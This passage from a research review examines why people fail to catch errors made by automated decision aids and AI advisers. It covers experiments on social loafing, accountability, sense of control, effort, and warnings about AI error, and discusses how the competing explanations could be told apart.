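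Social loafing could explain such a drop, but so could the multiplication problems, which left the co-pilots less time to watch the gauges. The two students may also have tended to miss the same events because both were waiting for the aid to announce them. In that case, a second person would add little even if both tried as hard as they would alone. To prevent a commission error, the co-pilot also had to notice the contradiction and speak up before the pilot pressed the button. The experiment recorded what each crew did, so it cannot show which member failed to look.

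In a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, 48 professional pilots flying in two-person crews also showed automation bias. This shows that a colleague does not eliminate the bias in professionals, but not whether a colleague reduces it, because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel looked more directly at what individuals do. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), 46 people worked on three tasks based on those of chemical plant operators, one of which was to monitor an automated process. Some worked alone. Others learned that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. A third group also had a crewmate, but expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report the results to them.

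People who had a crewmate and expected no feedback cross-checked the automation significantly less than people in either of the other groups, and were more likely to miss its unexpected failures. Cymek later ran two more experiments on monitoring in pairs, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Cymek and colleagues cite them as evidence that loafing can occur in teams of only two.

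The group that expected feedback is especially useful for separating the explanations, because its members also had a crewmate and their own checks were just as dispensable. If people had checked less only because someone else would probably catch a failure, the promise of feedback should have made no difference. Apparently it mattered to people that someone would notice how well they did their own share, as research on human groups would predict.

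The experiment also helps explain Skitka's result, since a pair can miss as much as one person if each member checks less. But the loafing came from sharing the work with another human. All three groups monitored the automation, and the experiment did not vary whether they thought of it as a partner. It is therefore good evidence that sharing a task can reduce verification, but only indirect evidence that people share responsibility with the machine.

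### Inspecting what a robot has already checked

Testing the hypothesis about machines requires a machine partner. Onnasch and Panayotidis tried this in 2020 with a task in which people filled gift bags with the right number and colours of cotton balls. As Cymek and colleagues describe it, participants worked once alone and once with a partner, who was either a person or a robot. They filled as many bags with a partner as alone, and made no more mistakes. Those who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. Counting filled bags may be too crude a measure, and packing bags gives people little reason to depend on a partner's judgment.

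Cymek and colleagues then used a task closer to the radiologist's. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were split into four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered.

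About half of the students worked alone while an industrial robot arm called Panda inspected other boards. The rest checked boards that Panda had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last.

Of those five, students with the robot found 3.3 on average (66%) and students working alone found 4.2 (84%). Students with the robot searched as much of each board as the others and spent as long on it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and her colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed, as in the looking-but-not-seeing account.

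This may be social loafing of a kind that mouse movements cannot show. But the students working alone might have done better on the final block because they had much more practice at spotting defects for themselves. By then, they had searched for 72 defects without help, while those working with the robot had seen a red mark around every one.

The groups had also learned different things about unmarked boards. Students with the robot had seen 240 boards with no unmarked defects, so they had good reason to require stronger evidence before reporting one, regardless of how responsible they felt for finding it. The marks may also have drawn their attention away from other parts of the board.

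The researchers could have isolated the effect of having a partner by giving another group the same red marks and describing them as the output of a measuring instrument. If that group found more of the missed defects than the students who got the marks from a teammate, neither practice nor the marks could explain the difference. Adding a group with a human partner would show whether people loaf more or less with a robot.

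Other features of the experiment may have hidden some loafing. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* notes that the students saw the robot's results but did not work with it directly, and that people in a laboratory know they are being watched. If loafing depends on going unnoticed, it should be worse in a factory. But skilled inspectors might care more about their work than students taking part for course credit, so the effect could be smaller there. Cymek told Robohub that researchers need to test the idea in real workplaces with people who routinely work alongside robots.

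### Making people answer for their decisions

If people check less because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in an experiment with 181 participants. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They also verified the aid's output more often, which suggests that the improvement came from checking rather than from a general reluctance to follow the aid.

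The result shows that people can avoid many of these errors if they have a reason to, but that reason may not have been a stronger sense of responsibility. Being accountable for accuracy also gives people a specific goal, and they generally work harder towards one than when they are just trying to do well. A student might check the gauges more because she knows the experimenters care about accuracy, even if she never felt that the aid had taken over her responsibility.

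One result from the crew experiment counts slightly against this alternative. Telling students that they *must* verify every directive gave them a very specific goal, yet it did not reliably reduce commission errors. Perhaps a goal helps only if someone will ask whether you met it.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than students whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. This result fits the idea that accountable people rely less on a poor aid. However, the less reliable aid gave less good advice as well as more bad advice, so the number of identification errors does not directly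 measure commission errors.

Professional pilots responded differently. In their 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable and found no significant effect on performance. When they reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

One reading is that responsibility matters only if a person has internalized it, and that an experimenter can add little to what a professional already feels. Pilots are responsible for their passengers' lives every working day, while a student at a simulator is normally accountable to nobody. But the researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability, so a conscientious pilot may both check her instruments and describe herself as accountable without either causing the other. Remembering that she checked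 carefully may also lead a pilot to say that she felt accountable.

Most research on accountability has studied people dealing with other people. Wilkins notes that accountability can reduce certain biases and encourage more complex thinking, but that few researchers have studied it with automation. Accountability combines the wish to look competent, the fear of having to explain a mistake and the feeling that the outcome is one's own, so if it reduces automation bias, any of these could be the reason.

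### Losing the feeling of control

Researchers have also studied how automation affects the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, summarise earlier experiments in which this feeling weakened as machines did more of a task. In one by Zanatto and co-workers, people felt less in control if the machine decided what to do or whether to do it, but not if it decided only when to do it.

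Agency and responsibility are related but distinct. A hospital director can feel responsible for a missed tumour without having controlled how anyone read the image. A radiologist may feel fully in control of her reading and still think that a miss would be the software's fault. Even so, it is plausible that people take less responsibility for results they don't feel they produced.

Chen and Zhang studied how the feeling of control affects risk-taking. Their participants inflated balloons on a screen, earning a small sum for each pump and losing a balloon's earnings if it burst. They could stop at any time and keep the money. In the first experiment, 55 people pumped some balloons by pressing a key each time. On the rest, the computer kept pumping after the first press until they told it to stop. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer,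 so they took less risk when the computer did the pumping.

The difference may have a cause other than agency. The automated balloon grew every 0.3 seconds, whereas the hand-pumped one stayed the same size while the person thought. Someone afraid of reacting too late would therefore have stopped the automated balloon earlier, however much control she felt.

The second experiment avoided this problem because the computer did all the pumping once a balloon had started. For the 43 participants, only the way a balloon started changed from one trial to the next. At one extreme, it started on its own, and at the other, participants could start it by pressing any key whenever they liked. After each balloon, they rated how much control they had felt over the inflation. The more the computer decided, the less control people reported and the less risk they took. The ratings fully *mediated* the effect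 on risk-taking, meaning that the level of automation no longer predicted risk-taking once the researchers took the ratings into account.

Support for the responsibility hypothesis would require the same kind of mediation, with felt responsibility as the mediator and reliance on wrong advice as the outcome. The balloon results also require some caution because participants gave their ratings after they knew what had happened, and someone whose balloon has just burst may feel less in control as a result. The risks people took may therefore have affected how much control they felt, as well as the other way around.

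In the third experiment, the researchers varied how often a decision aid missed events. With a more reliable aid, participants felt more in control and took more risks, and this feeling of control accounted for part of the increase in risk-taking. This does not look like responsibility passing to the machine, because if a better aid made people feel dispensable, they should have reported less control. The extra risk was also not necessarily a mistake, since it is reasonable to take more risks with an aid that misses less. In an earlier study, by contrast, Vantrepotte and co-workers (2023) found that people felt more agency with a less reliable system, perhaps because they had to be more involved.

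A weaker sense of control also does not seem to make people generally careless. In the first two experiments, people were more cautious when the machine did more. A pilot who feels she has little control over events might check her gauges more anxiously or stop checking them. The balloon task cannot show which, because it gave participants no contradictory evidence to check.

### Does the loss of responsibility cause the error?

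The only direct link between felt responsibility and errors with an aid comes from a questionnaire. At the end of the simulator experiment that compared aided and unaided students, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and about 0.6 for commission errors.

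With 39 students, the true correlation behind the observed 0.44 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66. A more basic problem is that the students' answers may describe what they did rather than why they did it. A student who left the gauges to the aid just to save effort could still truthfully say that it had allowed her to off-load responsibility. If students answered this way, a close link between their answers and their errors would be no surprise.

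The belief that the aid made one's responses more accurate was also clearly linked with both kinds of error. That belief is an ordinary reason to rely on the aid, and separate correlations cannot show whether responsibility mattered apart from it. Because students answered after the task, their errors may also have shaped their answers. A student who realised she had missed several gauge events might have found it comforting to think that watching the gauges had been the aid's job.

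The other experiments each provide evidence for only part of the causal chain. Accountability and the promise of individual feedback each changed how much people checked, but a change in checking does not show what people felt. In the robot experiment, Cymek and colleagues asked students to rate how responsible they had felt for the task. A single rating after the last board, in two groups of about 20 people, could not establish that a loss of responsibility had come first and led to the missed defects. Chen and Zhang did test mediation, but they tested whether a feeling of control mediated an effect on risk-taking. None of these experiments shows that people follow wrong advice because they feel less responsible.

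A direct test would assign responsibility, as researchers did in an experiment on personnel selection, and also record what people check. All participants could use the same diagnostic aid in AutoCAMS, with the same track record and the same warnings about its errors. The experimenters would tell half of them that they alone were responsible for a wrong repair, and the other half that the engineers who built the aid shared the responsibility. Both groups would need to risk losing the same amount of money. Otherwise, the first group might check more because a mistake would cost them more.

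Before the aid first fails, participants would also need to rate how responsible they feel, so that the failure could not influence the rating. But the question may remind them that the decision is theirs, and they might then check more. The researchers could test for this by asking only half of each group and comparing how the two halves behave.

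## Experiments that separate the explanations

Responsibility is one of nine explanations for automation bias, and support for it would not rule out the other eight. To compare them, researchers need situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives a simple prediction from each explanation of whether people will make more or fewer errors when the aid is wrong or silent. The recall column gives how well people who made the error should be able to report the contrary data afterwards, which is a measurement rather than a change to the task.

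| Mechanism | Harder checks | Higher pay | Advice after judgment | Human label | Brighter mark | Shared responsibility | Recall of contrary data | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | More | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Same | More | Poor, never opened | Fewer |
| Thinking intuitively | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | Same | Same | Poor | Fewer |
| Checking less data | More | Fewer | Fewer | Same | More | More | Poor, never opened | Fewer |
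| Attention drawn to marks | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | More | Same | Poor outside the marks | Same |
| Looking without taking in | Same | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Same | More | Poor, though opened | Fewer |
| Anchoring | Same | Same or fewer | Fewer | Same | Same | Same | Good, perhaps selective | Same |
| Attribute substitution | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | More | Same | Poor | Same |
| Belief in machine superiority | Same | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | Same | Good, if opened | Fewer |
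| Handing over responsibility | Same | Fewer | Same | Same | Same | More | Good or poor | Same |

Some entries are debatable, and each assumes that only one mechanism is at work. Even under that assumption, several columns barely separate the accounts. Giving advice after the person has judged should reduce errors under seven of the nine accounts, and an earlier failure should reduce them under five. The accounts based on saving effort and checking less data differ in only one column, because someone who is saving effort will check less data. The human label is the only manipulation that changes the prediction for just one account, and the label experiments gave that account little support.

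### Why one change rarely decides

Belief, effort and responsibility all affect whether a person checks. In the earlier example of the checking rule, the radiologist thinks the software errs on 5% of images and counts an uncaught error as a loss of 100, which makes a check worth 4. If she counts the effort of a check as a loss of 3, she checks. She will stop if she comes to believe the error rate is 3%, because a check is then worth only 2.4. She will also stop if she feels responsible for only 60 of the 100, which again makes a check worth 2.4, or if a slow computer raises the effort to 5. A log of the files she opened would look the same in all three cases.

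A change that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. If the effort of a check is only 1, halving the loss she feels lowers the check's value from 4 to 2, which is still more than the effort, so she keeps checking. An experimenter would conclude that responsibility makes no difference, although she feels less responsible.

Many experimental changes also affect more than one possible cause of the bias. If someone tells her that a senior colleague drew the circle, she may change her mind about how accurate it is and also expect the colleague to share the blame for a mistake.

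Asking people how much they trust the aid doesn't separate the explanations, because trust and dependence on automation often correlate only weakly, according to slides from a National Academies event. People use automation they distrust when their workload is high or their employer requires it, and they ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves.

### Advice before and after a judgment

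In the soldier-detection studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students seemed to rely on the aid too much when its answer came first. They made errors 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. When its answer came last, most chose to have their pay based on their own record, even if they knew that the aid had done better.

Belief in machine superiority doesn't easily explain why students refused to let the aid's record earn their coupons. If they followed the aid because they thought it could see soldiers better than they could, they should also have wanted to use its record. Choosing that record would have taken no effort, so the wish to save effort doesn't explain the refusal either. Anchoring and attribute substitution fit the result better, since both require the suggestion to be present while the person is judging.

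But the two tasks differ in more than the timing of the advice. Following the aid on one slide is a way to resolve a doubt, whereas choosing between two complete records requires students to judge their own ability. Students had also had time to see the aid make mistakes before they chose, so those who initially thought highly of it could have changed their minds.

The students' error rates of 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right may also overstate how much they relied on it. These figures come from an experiment described in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, in which 91 students viewed 226 slides with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. A student would produce both figures if she copied the aid on 14% of slides, whether or not it was right, and made errors on about 15% of the slides she judged alone. Her error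 rate would be 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.15 = 27% when the aid was wrong and 0.86 × 0.15 = 13% when it was right.

By this estimate, students mostly ignored the aid even when its answer came first. The estimate assumes that the slides the aid got wrong were no harder than the others, and it averages over three aids of very different quality. Still, students may have relied on the aid only a little in one situation and almost not at all in the other. The legal and veterinary experiments, which used the same measure for both orders, also found that order had only small effects on decisions people made while they could see the advice.

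Other research also finds that people hold back from useful aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a signal detection experiment in which 127 participants used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. A general belief that machines are superior should have made it easy to depend on the best aids.

People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may seldom change it. Participants in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) changed only about 16% of their initial labels after seeing an AI's suggestions, and still disagreed with the AI on about 52%. In interviews, they most often reported moderate trust and described the suggestions as a reference point. They may have weighed each suggestion and rejected it, or they may simply have disliked changing their answers.

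### Effort and attitudes in one experiment

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied effort, pay and early experience in a single experiment. They had already asked many of the participants what they thought of AI. The 2,784 online workers each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, with errors like those language models make.

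Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures, while others only had to reject it. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of their pay of £1.95. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

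Participants who had to enter the right value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but also rejected fewer of the right ones. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other factors. The requirement did not make decisions worse overall, although Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that people let through.

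In signal detection terms, participants seem to have raised their response criterion for calling a figure wrong. The requirement did not make checking much harder, because someone who had found the right number in the table only had to type it in. This extra work came after the check and fell on those who disagreed. Some participants may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and sensibly concluded that the AI was right. The result therefore supports a modest version of the effort account, in which people avoid the work that disagreement brings, but does not show that they looked less carefully at the tables.

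In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), agreeing with the AI took the extra work instead. Students chose which of eight AI suggestions to adopt for a piece of writing. Four suggestions were sound and four were flawed, and some students had to write a justification before adopting one. If people are only avoiding work, this rule should make them adopt fewer suggestions of both kinds. If writing a reason makes them think, they should mainly adopt fewer of the flawed ones.

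In the emissions experiment, neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a clear difference. This is only weak evidence against the effort account, which predicts that pay will help, and against the idea that people check less after seeing an aid succeed. The bonus was a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, worth 7.5 pence on average. Three tables also gave participants little experience with the aid, and they apparently had to notice the early errors themselves to learn from them.

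Much of the inaccuracy had little to do with motivation. Participants caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Higher pay would not help someone who does not understand the rules spot such an error. The experiment also had no group that read the tables unaided, so it cannot show how many errors the AI's figures caused.

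Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Because the survey came first, the task could not have shaped their survey answers, as it could have in Shaw and Nave's experiments. This is some of the better evidence that beliefs about AI affect whether people catch its errors.

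The result is still a correlation, because a long-held suspicion of technology can't be randomly assigned. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and their suspicion improved their accuracy because the figures were wrong on four of the seven tables. With an aid that errs on 5% of cases, they might have been less accurate than the others. People can like AI in general without believing that it reads emissions tables better than they do, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

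### Warning people or making them responsible

The personnel-selection experiment compared two reasons for checking. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to imagine they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could see these errors only if they left the overview page and opened the applicants' profiles.

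A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Both of these groups were therefore told to check. In the checking rule, the warning about errors raises q and responsibility raises L.

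People who had read the warning checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. People given the responsibility instruction did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure.

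This is weak evidence against the idea that people fail to check because they feel the decision isn't theirs. The estimated effect of responsibility was 2.2 extra detailed pages, with an interval from −3.9 to 8.2. That interval includes the warned group's 6.9 extra pages, so the experiment does not show that a warning works better than responsibility. The warning had a significant effect on only four of 18 measures of checking.

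It is also unclear how much more responsible the instruction made participants feel. Those who received it agreed more than the control group (3.5 versus 2.6 out of 5) that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. But that statement combines checking, responsibility and a law that the other groups' instructions did not mention. Students in a laboratory may also all have felt responsible already, so the instruction would have had little effect. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, by contrast, accountability did increase checking.

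The extra checking did not lead to better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 suitable applicants out of five, so there was little room to improve. Across all participants, opening more profile pages was correlated with better choices, at about 0.3 to 0.5. The warned group could have gained nothing because they looked at the information without taking it in. A simpler explanation, at least for the second job, is that they did their extra reading in the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the errors. A warning that an aid makes mistakes may increase checking without helping people check the right things.

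### Wrong advice and missing advice

Researchers can also test the explanations by comparing wrong advice with missing advice. When an aid wrongly diagnoses a fault, its user can anchor on the diagnosis, substitute it for the evidence or believe it. When the aid fails to give any advice, the user has no diagnosis to rely on in these ways, but a user who has stopped monitoring is still likely to miss the fault.

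In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) designed an experiment to contrast automation bias with complacency. They examined how people respond to an aid's first failure after repeatedly seeing it work correctly. They attribute the response to incorrect advice to automation bias and the response to missing advice to complacency.

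Studying the first failure matters because people change their behaviour once they notice a failure. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid missed two faults before it gave a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show which kind of failure is more dangerous.

As an invented example, suppose people get 10% of faults wrong without an aid, 30% when the aid unexpectedly gives no advice, and 50% when it gives wrong advice. Reduced monitoring could then account for the first 20-point increase in errors, and the wrong advice would add another 20 points. If people made as many errors when the aid gave no advice as when it gave wrong advice, there would be no additional errors to attribute to anchoring or substitution.

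The subtraction works only if people recognize that the aid has given no answer. An operator who can see that the aid has switched itself off knows that she has to find the fault herself. But when an aid leaves a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, the lack of a mark can act as wrong advice that there is no cancer, which may be why readers in the 2004 study lost the most accuracy on unmarked cancers.

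### Errors that outlast the aid

If an aid influences people only while its advice is on the screen, removing the aid should restore their own judgment. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with simulated tissue samples of dark and light cells. Participants used the majority colour to decide whether each patient had a fictitious disease. A label from a simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

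In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those without it. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. On samples of the same type, people who had used the AI were still wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. In a third experiment, errors fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off.

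Several mechanisms cannot directly explain these later errors. The screen showed no label in the second phase, so participants had no label to draw their attention, to obey or to copy to save effort, and no partner to take over the work. Any of these mechanisms might have caused the original errors, but something else must have made them persist into the second phase.

Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to return to careful processing after relying on the AI, or may have learned a new way to classify the samples from its labels. Results on the other samples favour the second explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells are just as close to an even split, so careless participants should have struggled with those too. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI got only 2% of those samples wrong once the AI was off.

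They also saw five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and classified an average of 2.9 of them in the direction of the AI's mistake, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used the AI. A lasting shift in the response criterion would explain all of these results. Participants would now accept weaker evidence for one diagnosis, so they would misclassify samples just to one side of an even split but not those on the other side.

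Learning from the AI's labels is compatible with believing them, since a person might shift her criterion because she takes the labels for correct answers. In the second experiment, participants who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate, but they gave the ratings afterwards, and the link did not reappear in the third experiment. More than half of the AI's users in the second experiment, and 81% of participants in the third, reported noticing mistakes in its advice. These people cannot have thought the AI infallible, but they may not have realised that it was wrong about every sample of one type.

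Half of the participants in the third experiment did the task in the opposite order, first alone and then with the AI. Their errors on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% once the AI's labels appeared. Practice did not protect them, so it is hard to blame the errors on people not knowing how to classify the samples. Judging each sample before seeing its label might still have helped, but the experiment did not test that.

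None of these experiments included a human adviser who made the same mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people become more biased after repeatedly interacting with a biased AI, and it mentions two ways AI advice may differ from human advice. An AI's judgments tend to be less noisy, and people may perceive them differently. If people pick up the bias because the AI's errors are consistent, an equally consistent human should do just as much harm, since a consistent error is easier to learn whoever makes it. If people copy the AI because they trust machines, the human should do less harm.

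### Warnings that raise doubt

A later series of experiments with the same task comes closer to separating belief from doubt. In the first experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some of their 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. With the AI's labels on the screen, these groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples, respectively.

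Afterwards, the students who had received no information estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, so they slightly underrated the AI, yet they followed it the most. In the 2023 experiments, people without the AI had misclassified only about 1% of all the samples, so students with a fair idea of both error rates had good reason to trust their own judgment. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people follow an aid because they overestimate its accuracy, although the students may have formed their estimates only towards the end.

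The comparison between the two wordings is less informative. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" describe the same accuracy, so a difference between them would suggest that wording affects how readily people feel doubt. The two informed groups did not differ significantly, though Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error. The clearest difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read neither statement, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI.

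In the next experiment, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read it misclassified about 17% of the critical samples while using the AI, compared with about 30% for the others. When both groups later worked without the AI, the error rates were about 14% and 28%. The warning offered no extra money and didn't make the samples easier to inspect, so neither the stakes nor the effort of checking can explain the difference.

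The warning had at most a small effect on beliefs. Warned participants estimated the AI's error rate at 24% and the others at 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. These estimates come only from participants who had noticed errors, and more of the warned group had noticed them (93% compared with 82%). The result fits the dual-process prediction that a simple prompt should help, even if it hardly changes anyone's opinion of the aid. The warning could also have helped by raising q at the start, before participants had any experience with the aid.

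A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group who read the same warning but classified every sample without the AI. Warned participants who used the AI knew that it could be wrong and had the evidence in front of them in every trial, but they still made more errors than this group.
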